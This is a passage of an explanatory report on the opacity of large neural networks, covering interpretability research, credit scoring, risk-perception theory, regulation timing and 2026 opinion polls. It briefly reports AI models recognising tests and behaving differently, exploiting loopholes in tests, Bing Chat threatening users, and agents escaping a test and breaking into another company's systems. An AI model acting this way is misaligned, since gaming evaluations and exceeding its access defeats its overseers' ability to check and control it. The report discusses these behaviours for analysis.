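# The opacity of large neural networks: what interpretability can show, and how opacity bears on public trust and regulation

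## What makes a large neural network opaque

An artificial intelligence system is opaque when people cannot tell how it gets from its input to its output. Writers most often use the term for large neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and much automated decision-making. The companies that build these networks can explain only part of how they produce useful answers. People often argue that opacity frightens the public and lowers its trust, that it changes when and how governments regulate, and that research explaining how the networks work could undo both effects. Whether they are right depends first on what exactly people cannot see. Companies keep some of it secret, some is mathematics that most people never learned, and some of it nobody can follow, including the makers.

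### From input to output

A neural network does arithmetic on lists of numbers. Take a small one that a bank might use to judge loan applications. Its inputs are an applicant's income, debts and so on. Each unit (or "neuron") in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results together with a constant. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on; if not, it passes on zero:

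$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on until the last layer outputs a risk of default. The weights *w* and constants *b* are the network's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. The values *a* are its activations, which the network computes anew for each applicant.

Even in a single unit, the effect of income can depend on debts. Suppose the unit's weights are 0.5 on income and −1 on debts, with no constant. For an applicant with debts of 1, raising income from 4 to 5 raises the activation from 1 to 1.5. With debts of 3, the sum is negative at either income, so the unit outputs zero and the raise makes no difference. In a network with many layers, the effect of each input can depend on all the others.

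A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, treats text in much the same way. Software cuts the text into short pieces and turns each into a long list of numbers. The layers transform those lists, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next piece. Training sets the parameters, so nobody writes them by hand. It starts from random values, compares the network's output with the piece that actually came next in some existing text, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design this process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

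The maker of a large neural network has every number in it and still lacks an explanation of what it does. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that this is an odd position for a science. Researchers can read each weight exactly, rerun any input, and change any internal value to see what happens, while no biologist has that access to a living cell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the vision scientist David Marr's idea that an information-processing machine can be described at several levels. At the lowest level, implementation, a network is matrix multiplication, and researchers know essentially all there is to know about it. They know much less about the higher levels, which are the algorithm (what steps the network takes, and what its internal values stand for) and the goal that the algorithm serves. If a bank's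 network refused an applicant, its maker could print a complete and correct record of every multiplication that led to the refusal, but the record would not explain why the network refused.

Large neural networks are opaque partly because of their size. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) puts current models at hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. Reading a hundred billion of them at one per second, without stopping, would take more than three thousand years. A network this large would be easier to understand if each part had one job, as early researchers hoped. But Sharkey and colleagues recount that single units responded to several unrelated things, and that larger components, such as whole layers, did not separate functions any more cleanly. Much current work therefore looks for better parts than the ones the architecture supplies, for instance by using sparse autoencoders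 (second networks that rewrite a model's activity as a few active patterns at a time) and by tracing circuits (connected patterns that do a job together).

Networks also reach right answers by methods people would not guess. Some image models identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small network that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 gives 2) used a Fourier transform, in effect treating the numbers as waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect. Anyone who saw only the answers would probably have supposed that the network adds the numbers and takes the remainder, which correctly predicts the answers but is not how the network computes them.

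### A score that anyone can add up

By contrast, the credit score that SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, introduced in 2026 adds up points for twelve criteria, and the total runs from 100 to 999. Someone with no payment default on file gets 264 points for that criterion. According to SCHUFA, someone who has just settled a default gets 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 from two years on. SCHUFA also publishes the full scale for time at the current address, which starts at 0 for people who moved in less than seven months ago, reaches 63 in the tenth year and stops at 94 after twenty. It lists 55 points for having a property loan or a guarantee for one, and none for having neither. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) includes a table of the maximum points for all twelve criteria, which add up to exactly 999.

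Now imagine a woman who has the maximum on every line except these. She moved house three months ago, she has no property loan, and fourteen months ago she settled an old unpaid bill. She loses 94, 55 and 129 points, which leaves 721. There is nothing further to say about how the score came out at 721. She can also work out what would change it: in ten months the settled bill will cost her 17 points less. In symbols the score is

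$$S = p_1(x_1) + p_2(x_2) + \dots + p_{12}(x_{12})$$

where each *p* is one line of the table. Moving house after twenty years costs 94 points whatever the other eleven lines contain, and that is the property the bank's network lacked after a single unit.

Even the SCHUFA points score leaves open why an address is worth 94 points. SCHUFA gives a statistical reason, that people who have lived only a short time at a home run a higher risk of payment difficulties. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports Søgaard's distinction between inference-opacity, where it is unclear why an input gives a particular output, and training-opacity, where it is unclear why the training data led to particular parameters. A large network is opaque in both ways, while the points score has only training-opacity, and to a lesser degree.

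### Three sources of opacity, and what each calls for

Much of the later literature starts from Jenna Burrell's 2016 account of three sources of opacity, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) lists as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. Cognitive mismatch is her term for the gap between optimisation over a vast number of dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

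Secrecy is the easiest source of opacity to describe. COMPAS is a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that its statistics are simple, and that any reviewer with statistical training could assess them if the owner did not protect them as a trade secret. The remedy is an order to disclose. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) proposes how courts might frame one, with minimum disclosures and rules on who must prove that secrecy is justified. Such orders are hard to get because companies and governments both have an interest in concealment, as *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) notes. Germany's new SCHUFA credit score has not solved the problem either. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?*, only around 25 percent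 of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched. A consumer advocate told Jäger that it remains unclear which score a given company uses in the meantime.

Opacity that comes from a lack of technical knowledge calls for a different remedy. *The Tyranny of Data?* suggests teaching more people how algorithms work and letting independent experts advise people affected by an automated decision. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) cites a similar point by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, that judges and governments can handle a merely complicated system by calling in specialists. This works as long as some specialist understands the system.

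Even specialists do not understand computation on the scale of a large neural network, and publishing the weights would only give the public what the maker already has. One alternative is to use a simpler model. *The Tyranny of Data?* warns that this may reduce accuracy, while *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* holds that the difference is often small, and that organisations choose how inscrutable to be when they choose their algorithms. The second view seems strong for decisions like credit scoring, which depend on a dozen or so facts about a person. It does not apply to language models, because a simple points table cannot write an essay or a computer program. For these models, the remaining option is to keep the network and find out what it does, which is the aim of interpretability research.

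That research directly addresses only scale among the sources of opacity on Burrell's list. Even the best tools don't help an outsider if the company withholds the weights, and a discovery about a model's internals doesn't teach a loan applicant statistics. Explanations can relieve a lack of knowledge, as *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) holds, but in a large network someone must first find out what there is to explain. These sources also overlap in practice. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats opacity as depending on the user as well as the system, and observes that the number of connections can prevent people from understanding a network even if they could understand each connection.

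### Understanding a system and trusting it

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs, and also the name of the research that aims to increase it. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict what it will do, even on new inputs, or to achieve some other practical end, such as controlling it. An explanation is an account, for a particular audience, of why a system gave a particular output. It is faithful to the extent that it matches the computation that produced the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi insist that matching the outputs is not enough, so the natural guess about how the clock-arithmetic network works would not be faithful by their standard.

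Transparency is disclosure about a system or its maker, and it can leave the computation unexplained. A developer may publish its test results and a list of its training data without helping anyone understand why the model gave a certain answer. Even when disclosure covers the whole computation, people may not feel that they have an explanation. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by vzbv, the federation of German consumer advice centres, collects complaints about SCHUFA's credit score that the centres received between March and May 2026, after the points table became public and anyone could recompute a score. Customers wrote that they could not tell which factors had lowered their scores and that SCHUFA answered specific questions with general remarks. One asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Another, with more than 300,000 euros at hand and no debts, felt wronged by a score of 695.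 The federation chose striking cases and warns that they don't show how common such complaints are. Many of the writers had also just seen their rating fall, which would annoy people under any system.

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. Reliance is following the system's advice in practice, and overreliance is following its advice when that advice is wrong.

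Suppose a judge trusts COMPAS because it is statistical and the state paid for it. Her trust is real but unwarranted. Rost cites research by Dressel and Farid in which the tool predicted reoffending no better, or only marginally better, than untrained volunteers, and an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. If the judge passes a harsher sentence because of a high score, she relies on the tool, and if the defendant would never have reoffended, she has relied on it too much. A colleague might distrust the tool and use it anyway, because it is in the file and everyone else does. A questionnaire about trust would miss most of these distinctions between trusting the tool, having good reason to trust it, and relying on it.

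Well-founded trust does not always need an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that people can believe an oracle on its track record, although they want researchers to have better grounds. A fluent explanation of COMPAS might well raise the judge's confidence in it, which would be a bad outcome.

### Four claims in one argument

The argument that interpretability research could calm the public and change the politics of AI depends on four claims being true, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

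The first claim to examine is that opacity causes fear or distrust. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes that people outside the field are often "surprised and alarmed" to learn that developers do not understand how their own models work. He may be right about the people he has met, but alarm at AI's opacity is hard to distinguish from alarm at its power. Theories of how people judge risk give reasons to expect opacity to cause fear or distrust. Opinion surveys can show how many people worry and what they say worries them, but showing that opacity is the cause requires an experiment that varies how much people can see of a system while keeping the system the same.

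Another claim is that explanations raise trust. Sharkey and colleagues list trust among the benefits they expect from understanding AI systems, but they don't test this. The evidence on this claim comes from experiments on people. Some measure how much participants value an explanation relative to other things they want, such as accuracy. Others give an explanation to one group and withhold it from another. The more useful experiments record what participants did with bad advice as well as how they felt about the system.

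Studies of the public cannot settle whether current methods supply true explanations. The evidence on that question consists of mathematical proofs about explanation methods (such as feature attribution, which divides credit for an output among the inputs), tests of those methods on models, laboratory studies of what happens inside language models, and developers' own reports of what the methods found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for the internal causes of a network's behaviour, rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. *Brokerage in the Black Box* is more pessimistic and treats opacity as a lasting property of such systems.

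The last claim is that opacity changes when and how governments regulate. Rost compared six forms of oversight, from American sentencing tools to the voluntary commitments of AI developers, and concluded that forced disclosure works for simple systems but fails for the most capable ones, which can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Rost did all the rating alone, and grants that the sample cannot separate the effect of the systems' capability from that of the weak institutions around them. The comparison is also better evidence of how governments regulate than of when. Legal texts show what lawmakers want explained, and to whom. The evidence on timing comes from case histories, which can establish what officials knew and what happened shortly before they acted, but not whether they would have acted at a different time if people had understood the technology.

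## Theories linking opacity to fear, trust and the timing of regulation

Psychologists were studying fear of poorly understood technology decades before neural networks became a public issue. In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic and his colleagues wanted to know why many people feared nuclear power far more than the number of deaths it had caused seemed to warrant. They asked students, members of two civic clubs and experts on risk to rate thirty activities and technologies on nine qualities, such as whether people ran the risk by choice, whether they could control it, and how well science understood it. Nuclear power was rated at or near the worst end of the scale on all nine.

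### Dread and the unknown

Slovic's review article, *Perception of risk* (1987), draws on a larger set of ratings, with 81 hazards and 18 qualities. Many of the qualities rose and fell together. Hazards that people thought uncontrollable they usually also thought catastrophic, and hazards that they thought new they usually also thought hard to observe. Factor analysis is a statistical method that replaces such clusters with a few underlying scores. With two factors, the average rating *r* of hazard *h* on quality *q*, measured from the mean, is roughly

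$$r_{hq} \approx a_q D_h + b_q U_h$$

Here *D* and *U* are the hazard's scores on two factors that Slovic called dread and unknown, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly the quality is associated with each factor. Dread covers lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. The unknown factor covers risks that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects, and unfamiliar to science or to the people exposed. A hazard can score high on one factor and low on the other. Microwave ovens, for example, scored high on the unknown factor but low on dread.

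The higher a hazard scored on the dread factor, the riskier lay people judged it to be and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce the risk. The unknown factor mattered much less. Experts' judgments of risk depended little on either factor and followed the expected number of deaths per year.

Opacity seems to belong to Slovic's "unknown" factor. If that is all it is, his results suggest that it makes AI seem strange without making people want much stricter rules. The match is loose, though, because the ratings concerned how well people knew the risk, not how well they understood the technology. Few drivers could explain a gearbox, but they have a fair idea of how cars kill people. Opacity might still increase dread, because someone who hears that a developer cannot explain its model may conclude that the developer cannot control it either, and lack of control is part of the dread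 factor. The claim that opacity frightens people into demanding regulation depends on this inference, and Slovic's ratings don't show that people make it.

Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* tells journalists that the harder a risk is to understand, the more people will probably fear it, and gives nuclear power and industrial chemicals as examples. But people also thought nuclear power was catastrophic and uncontrollable, so that example can't show that difficulty of understanding caused the fear. Slovic's data have a similar weakness, because they show which qualities occur together across many hazards, not how people's fear of one technology would change if they understood it better. Fear might even come first, if people who already fear a technology are quicker to believe that scientists don't understand it.

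### Prediction and control

Explanations might calm people because knowing the causes of events is useful. Psychologists since Fritz Heider in the 1950s have argued that people look for causes in order to predict and influence events. The woman with the SCHUFA score knew when her settled bill would begin to count less against her, so she could plan, whatever she thought of the score. An applicant turned down by a bank's neural network can't plan this way. If lack of control is part of dread, an explanation that restores some control should reduce dread, and perhaps also the wish for strict rules.

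This is a claim about how people feel, and a false explanation could produce the same feeling. If the bank tells the applicant that her income was too low, she will feel that she knows what to do, but a pay rise may not help if the network refused her because of her debts. A faithful explanation can also fail to calm people. It may show that nothing the applicant can change would have made a difference, or reveal something alarming about the system. For example, I doubt that many people would be reassured to learn that an image model recognised fish by the fishermen's fingers.

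Some evidence suggests that opacity in particular makes people less willing to take a program's advice. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) cites research on algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting a program's advice even after seeing it do well. People who find the program opaque are especially prone to it, as are experts.

### Trust without a mechanism

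In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that trust can be based on results. He granted that people have long expected experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will stand, because engineers know the relevant causes almost completely. But doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and lithium has steadied patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain.

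London added that relying on plausible explanations has done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible made recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed the theory to be false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, which many had expected to protect them. They developed more cancer than the comparison group and died at a higher rate.

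Defenders of interpretability often cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have put them in danger. London replied that the network was right about what happens under normal care, and that the mistake would be using it for a decision nobody had tested it on. He wanted regulators to approve each system for specific tasks, after trials against existing practice, and to keep checking it afterwards. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there was proof of some offsetting benefit.

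If London is right, people's trust in AI should depend mainly on its record and on the institutions that check it, and knowing the mechanism should add little. His argument is strongest for a tool with one task and a measurable outcome, and a chatbot has no single task to approve. The analogy with drugs also fails in one important way, because aspirin works the same whether or not the patient is in a trial, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Good results from a model that can recognise a test are weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, and this is a reason to look inside the model that doesn't arise in London's medical examples.

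### The doctor in between

Hatherley and colleagues accept that medicine relies on treatments nobody can explain, and that this is a powerful argument against banning opaque tools. But they argue that the more accurate tool is not always better for patients, because a doctor has to decide what to do with its output.

Suppose an opaque tool is right in 95 cases out of 100, while a doctor alone is right in 85. The doctor distrusts the tool and follows it only half the time, regardless of whether it is right. Together they get 90 cases right. If she instead had a tool that was right in 92 cases, but that she understood well enough to follow nine times out of ten, together they would get just over 91 right, a better result from a less accurate tool. If she followed both tools half the time, the opaque one would give the better result. The dispute therefore depends largely on how doctors behave.

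Some doctors also want something other than maximum accuracy. In a study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then judge themselves. Hospitals may not have to choose between accuracy and transparency. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models can be as accurate as neural networks on structured data such as medical records.

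London can accept much of this. He too wanted trials that measure what happens to patients, and their results would reflect any refusal by doctors to use a tool. Hatherley and colleagues say that doctors' preference for interpretable tools gives designers a reason to build them, even if the preference is a prejudice. This argument is weaker than it seems, because an explanation could persuade the same doctors while misrepresenting how the tool works. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

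### Knowledge that comes too late

The Collingridge dilemma bears on when governments act on AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires knowing about them while it is still possible to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough to justify it. By the time the harm is plain, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the knowledge comes late because young technologies are still changing and their effects appear only as people deploy them widely and build them into economic and social life. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that remain easy to correct.

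Opacity should make Collingridge's dilemma worse, because the makers of a large neural network have to run it to find out what it will do, whereas an engineer can calculate from a drawing whether a bridge will carry a lorry. Interpretability research could provide some of that knowledge earlier. But Collingridge was concerned with social consequences, many of which can't be predicted from how a technology works. Engineers understood the petrol engine without foreseeing what cars would do to cities. Even with a complete account of a language model's computation, a government would not know how students will use the model.

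Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. An earlier edition of their report, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), adds that a sudden leap in capabilities could make some risks impossible to mitigate. In Collingridge's account, regulators lose control gradually as society comes to depend on a technology, but with AI they could also lose it abruptly.

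A little arithmetic shows why severity matters. Say a rule costs *c* if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and waiting costs *L* if it turns out to be real. If the danger is real with probability *p*, and the rule works, acting early is cheaper on average when

$$pL > (1-p)c$$

If a needless rule would be as bad as the harm it was meant to prevent, the rule is justified only when the danger is more likely than not. If the harm would be fifty times as bad, a probability of 2 per cent is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without the formula. It argues that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable when the harm would be severe, although developers can put off addressing some risks until there is more evidence about the capabilities involved.

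The weak point is *p*, the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of it are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. Engineers could estimate a bridge's risk of collapse from its design, even without past collapses, but opacity largely prevents this for neural networks.

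### How much evidence is enough

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors called for evidence-based AI policy and wrote that highly committal policies should address only risks that meet a high standard of proof. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing, because companies hold much of it and have reasons not to share it. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years asking for more research to delay regulation.

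Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly. They list fifteen goals, including registration of the most capable models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. None of the fifteen requires a developer to explain a model's computation, so they would produce transparency directly but interpretability only indirectly.

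By 2025 the two camps had moved closer. Bommasani and his co-authors, by then a slightly larger group, also urged governments to produce evidence through testing before release, public disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers, and they warned of the same tactics by tobacco and oil companies. Casper and colleagues had also complained that five of the 2024 authors failed to disclose ties to industry, and the 2025 version lists such ties. The two camps still disagree, mainly about how much proof a government needs before it restricts what developers do. A ban needs a stronger case than a requirement to report incidents, which does little harm if the danger proves imaginary and which the inequality above therefore favours even at a low *p*.

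### Rival predictions about timing

These theories disagree about how opacity affects when governments regulate. Opacity may hasten regulation by causing dread. On this view, people learn that developers cannot explain their models, conclude that nobody controls them, and press politicians for strict rules. If so, governments would act sooner on poorly understood technologies than on familiar ones that do similar damage, and the pressure would ease when researchers explained how the technology works. This view would be weakened if people who learned of a system's opacity became no keener on regulation, or if governments took just as long to regulate poorly understood hazards as well-understood ones.

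Opacity may instead delay regulation, because it leaves harm unproven and gives opponents a reason to wait. Members of Congress made such an argument in 2024, when a California bill on advanced AI reached Governor Gavin Newsom. They wrote to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models, and he vetoed the bill, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". But a fully transparent model that nobody had yet misused would also have had no record of harm, so the episode doesn't show that opacity caused the gap in the evidence. If opacity does cause delay, rules should tend to follow soon after scientists explain how a product does harm. It would be evidence against the idea if governments regulate on statistics alone, before anyone understands the mechanism, or if they wait for years after scientists have explained it.

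The two effects could cancel each other out, so a study that found no overall link between opacity and the date of regulation would not show that opacity is irrelevant. Researchers would have to look separately at what the public demanded and at the reasons officials gave for waiting.

Alternatively, opacity may matter little compared with accidents, elections and lobbying. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argue that events experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern and large social and economic effects because hazards interact with psychological, social and cultural processes that can magnify the response. If this view is right, governments will act after a shocking event or a change of power, whether or not anyone understands the technology. Evidence that governments often regulate opaque technologies without such a trigger would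 count against it.

Slovic's work suggests that opacity could amplify the effects of an accident. He observed that a train crash may kill many people and cause little lasting alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in a poorly understood system, such as a nuclear reactor, can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Opacity would then have little effect until an accident happened. One could test this by comparing accidents of similar size, in countries with similar politics, involving technologies that people understood to different degrees. If governments responded equally fast whether or not people understood the technology, opacity would not have amplified the effects of the accidents.

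## Opinion surveys on AI, and what they say about opacity

Pollsters found Americans uneasy about AI in the autumn of 2026, however they worded the question. AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 per cent too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. People might answer "too quickly" because they fear for their jobs, fear criminals, or are alarmed that developers can't explain their own models. Only more specific questions could separate these reasons, and pollsters have asked far more about some than others.

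### American opinion in autumn 2026

The share of people who count as worried depends heavily on the answers a poll offers. ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked 2,545 adults on 9–13 October whether AI was good or bad for society. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a reprint of ABC's report, 57 per cent said bad and 42 per cent said good. Three weeks earlier, Ipsos had asked 1,277 adults a similar question for Reuters. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, only 39 per cent called AI's effect on society negative, 11 per cent called it positive, and the rest were unsure or gave no answer. Probably few of those without an answer made up their minds in the three weeks between the polls.

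Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five differently worded surveys and found more negative than positive answers in each. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer. The ratio of concerned to excited people was about two to one in 2021 and is now more than five to one. But Pew's 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, which may have made people think of something less worrying than a chatbot.

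Roser counted only surveys of randomly chosen participants, because polls of volunteers can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3 per cent did. That is a reason to give less weight to the CBS News poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, since its pollster, YouGov, uses a panel of volunteers. But its main finding, that pessimism about AI outweighs optimism, matches the results from random samples.

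Answers to questions about human extinction depend heavily on the wording. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that 73 per cent believe there is such a risk, but a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely, and the word "potentially" makes it easy to agree. When ABC and its partners asked two weeks later how high the risk of human extinction was, 33 per cent called it high. Both figures are probably sound, but only the second is much use for judging how likely people think extinction is.

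Support for regulation is broad under most question wordings. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 66 per cent of respondents wanted more regulation in October and 12 per cent wanted less. Two-thirds told ABC and its partners that the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent favoured making developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

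Support for regulation can still weaken when a survey question changes the alternative. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, includes an international survey by Ipsos and Google in which 58 per cent put advances in science and medicine first and 41 per cent preferred to protect industries through regulation. That question did not mention safety. Reuters and Ipsos left out medicine and asked Americans to choose between safe development and staying ahead of other countries. Safe development was the choice of 73 per cent, and 23 per cent chose staying ahead.

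During 2026, Americans' opinion of AI changed less than the priority they gave it. Quinnipiac found in March that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. By September the figure was 53 per cent, even though OpenAI had revealed over the summer that its agents (models that act on their own) had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. The share of negative answers in the Reuters/Ipsos series rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 in September, which could easily be chance in samples of that size. According to Navigator Research, the share of people who placed AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August, 16 in September and 21 in October. The summer's incidents may have made an existing worry more urgent without causing many more people to share it. Disputes over data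 centres and the midterm election campaign were also keeping AI in the news, so the rise in priority can't be attributed to the incidents alone.

### The dangers people name

Several of the autumn polls asked about particular dangers or priorities.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, from The Pulse of NH | Is there a high risk of this? | AI hacking secure computers 73%; loss of many jobs 65%; people unable to make their own decisions without AI 62%; more inequality 54%; human extinction 33% |
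| Quinnipiac University Poll | Which concerns you more? | People using AI to harm humanity 52%; autonomous AI agents harming humanity 33% |
| Navigator Research | What are your top two concerns? | Safety and security 44%; the economy 35%; society, including fake content and dependence on AI 35% |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | How important should this be in government policy? | Keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, each extremely or very important to about 80% |

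Most of these dangers would remain even if researchers could explain every model completely. An employer can replace a clerk with software that everybody understands, and a criminal can misuse a model whether or not it is opaque. Opacity most plausibly contributes to the fear of autonomous agents, because a developer who fully understood a model should be better able to predict when it would act against instructions. But when Quinnipiac made people choose, 33 per cent chose agents and more chose misuse by humans. Even if opacity explained all of the concern about agents, explaining the models would not remove the larger group's reasons for concern.

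A forced choice exaggerates that division, because people can have more than one fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using it to harm others. Navigator's largest category combines the two worries, since it covers cyberattacks and scams as well as AI threatening humanity.

Worry about work seems to affect people's other opinions about AI. CBS found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, while age and party made little difference. In Navigator's poll, 49 per cent of people who felt uneasy about their own finances or the country's economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29 per cent of those who felt confident. These findings don't show that money worries cause fear of AI, since some people may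 be pessimistic about both, but they do show that readers of a poll could easily mistake economic worry for a response to the technology itself.

Much of the distrust is aimed at AI companies and their leaders. Seventy-four per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders. In a poll of 1,690 adults on 18–19 June, Verasight (2026) found that 43 per cent thought the rules AI firms propose were meant to benefit the firms. An account of how a model computes its answers wouldn't tell these people whether the company puts profit before safety. It might help indirectly, because outside experts can check a developer's claims more thoroughly if they have some way to look inside the model. When Navigator asked respondents to pick the three regulators they would trust most from a list, 48 per cent included independent experts from outside government and the industry,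 and only 21 per cent included AI companies.

### Questions about understanding

The reports on these American polls give no figure for how many people think AI's makers understand it, or how many fear it because its makers don't. The lists of dangers that respondents chose from included jobs, hacking and extinction, but not "no one knows how it works". The polls newspapers quote most often therefore don't directly support the claim that opacity frightens the public, but they don't show that people are indifferent to it either.

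News coverage had raised the subject. On 4 September, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, that AI's creators admit they cannot fully control it because they do not fully understand it. That inference, from poor understanding to poor control, would connect opacity with dread in Slovic's scheme. AP-NORC's question about human control, asked three weeks later, comes close to it. But people can want humans to control even a weapon that is fully understood, so the 80 per cent who want AI under human control may not be thinking of opacity.

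Quinnipiac's question about what American AI companies should do next also comes close to measuring views on opacity, but doesn't isolate them. Thirty per cent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. An evaluator might look inside a model or only test what it does, as London recommended for medical tools, and the question doesn't separate the two.

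In the 2025 Ipsos AI Monitor, an annual international survey, over half of respondents agreed that they had a good understanding of what AI is. Since even the developers of a large network don't know how it arrives at its answers, these respondents probably meant only that they could say roughly what AI does and name some products that use it. A person can do both without knowing that AI is opaque.

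The Monitor's results over time are more informative. The share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 52 per cent again in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, though the mix of countries changed a little between years. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), part of the 32-country survey of June 2026, attributes the sudden shift to the arrival of ChatGPT and finds that attitudes have changed little since. Large networks were already opaque before ChatGPT, and people rated their own understanding of AI about the same before and after, but ChatGPT let millions of people see what such a network could do. This suggests that power and novelty did more than opacity to make people nervous, although for many of them ChatGPT was also the first opaque system they had knowingly used.

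Polls provide more evidence of the demand for transparency. In the 2025 Monitor, 79 per cent said products and services should have to disclose their use of AI. In Verasight's June poll, 89 per cent would require AI companies to publish the results of all their internal safety tests. A company could meet both demands and still be unable to explain any of its AI's answers. Other researchers have asked people to rate how important an explanation is to them, but people may want an explanation without being afraid.

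### The same models in different countries

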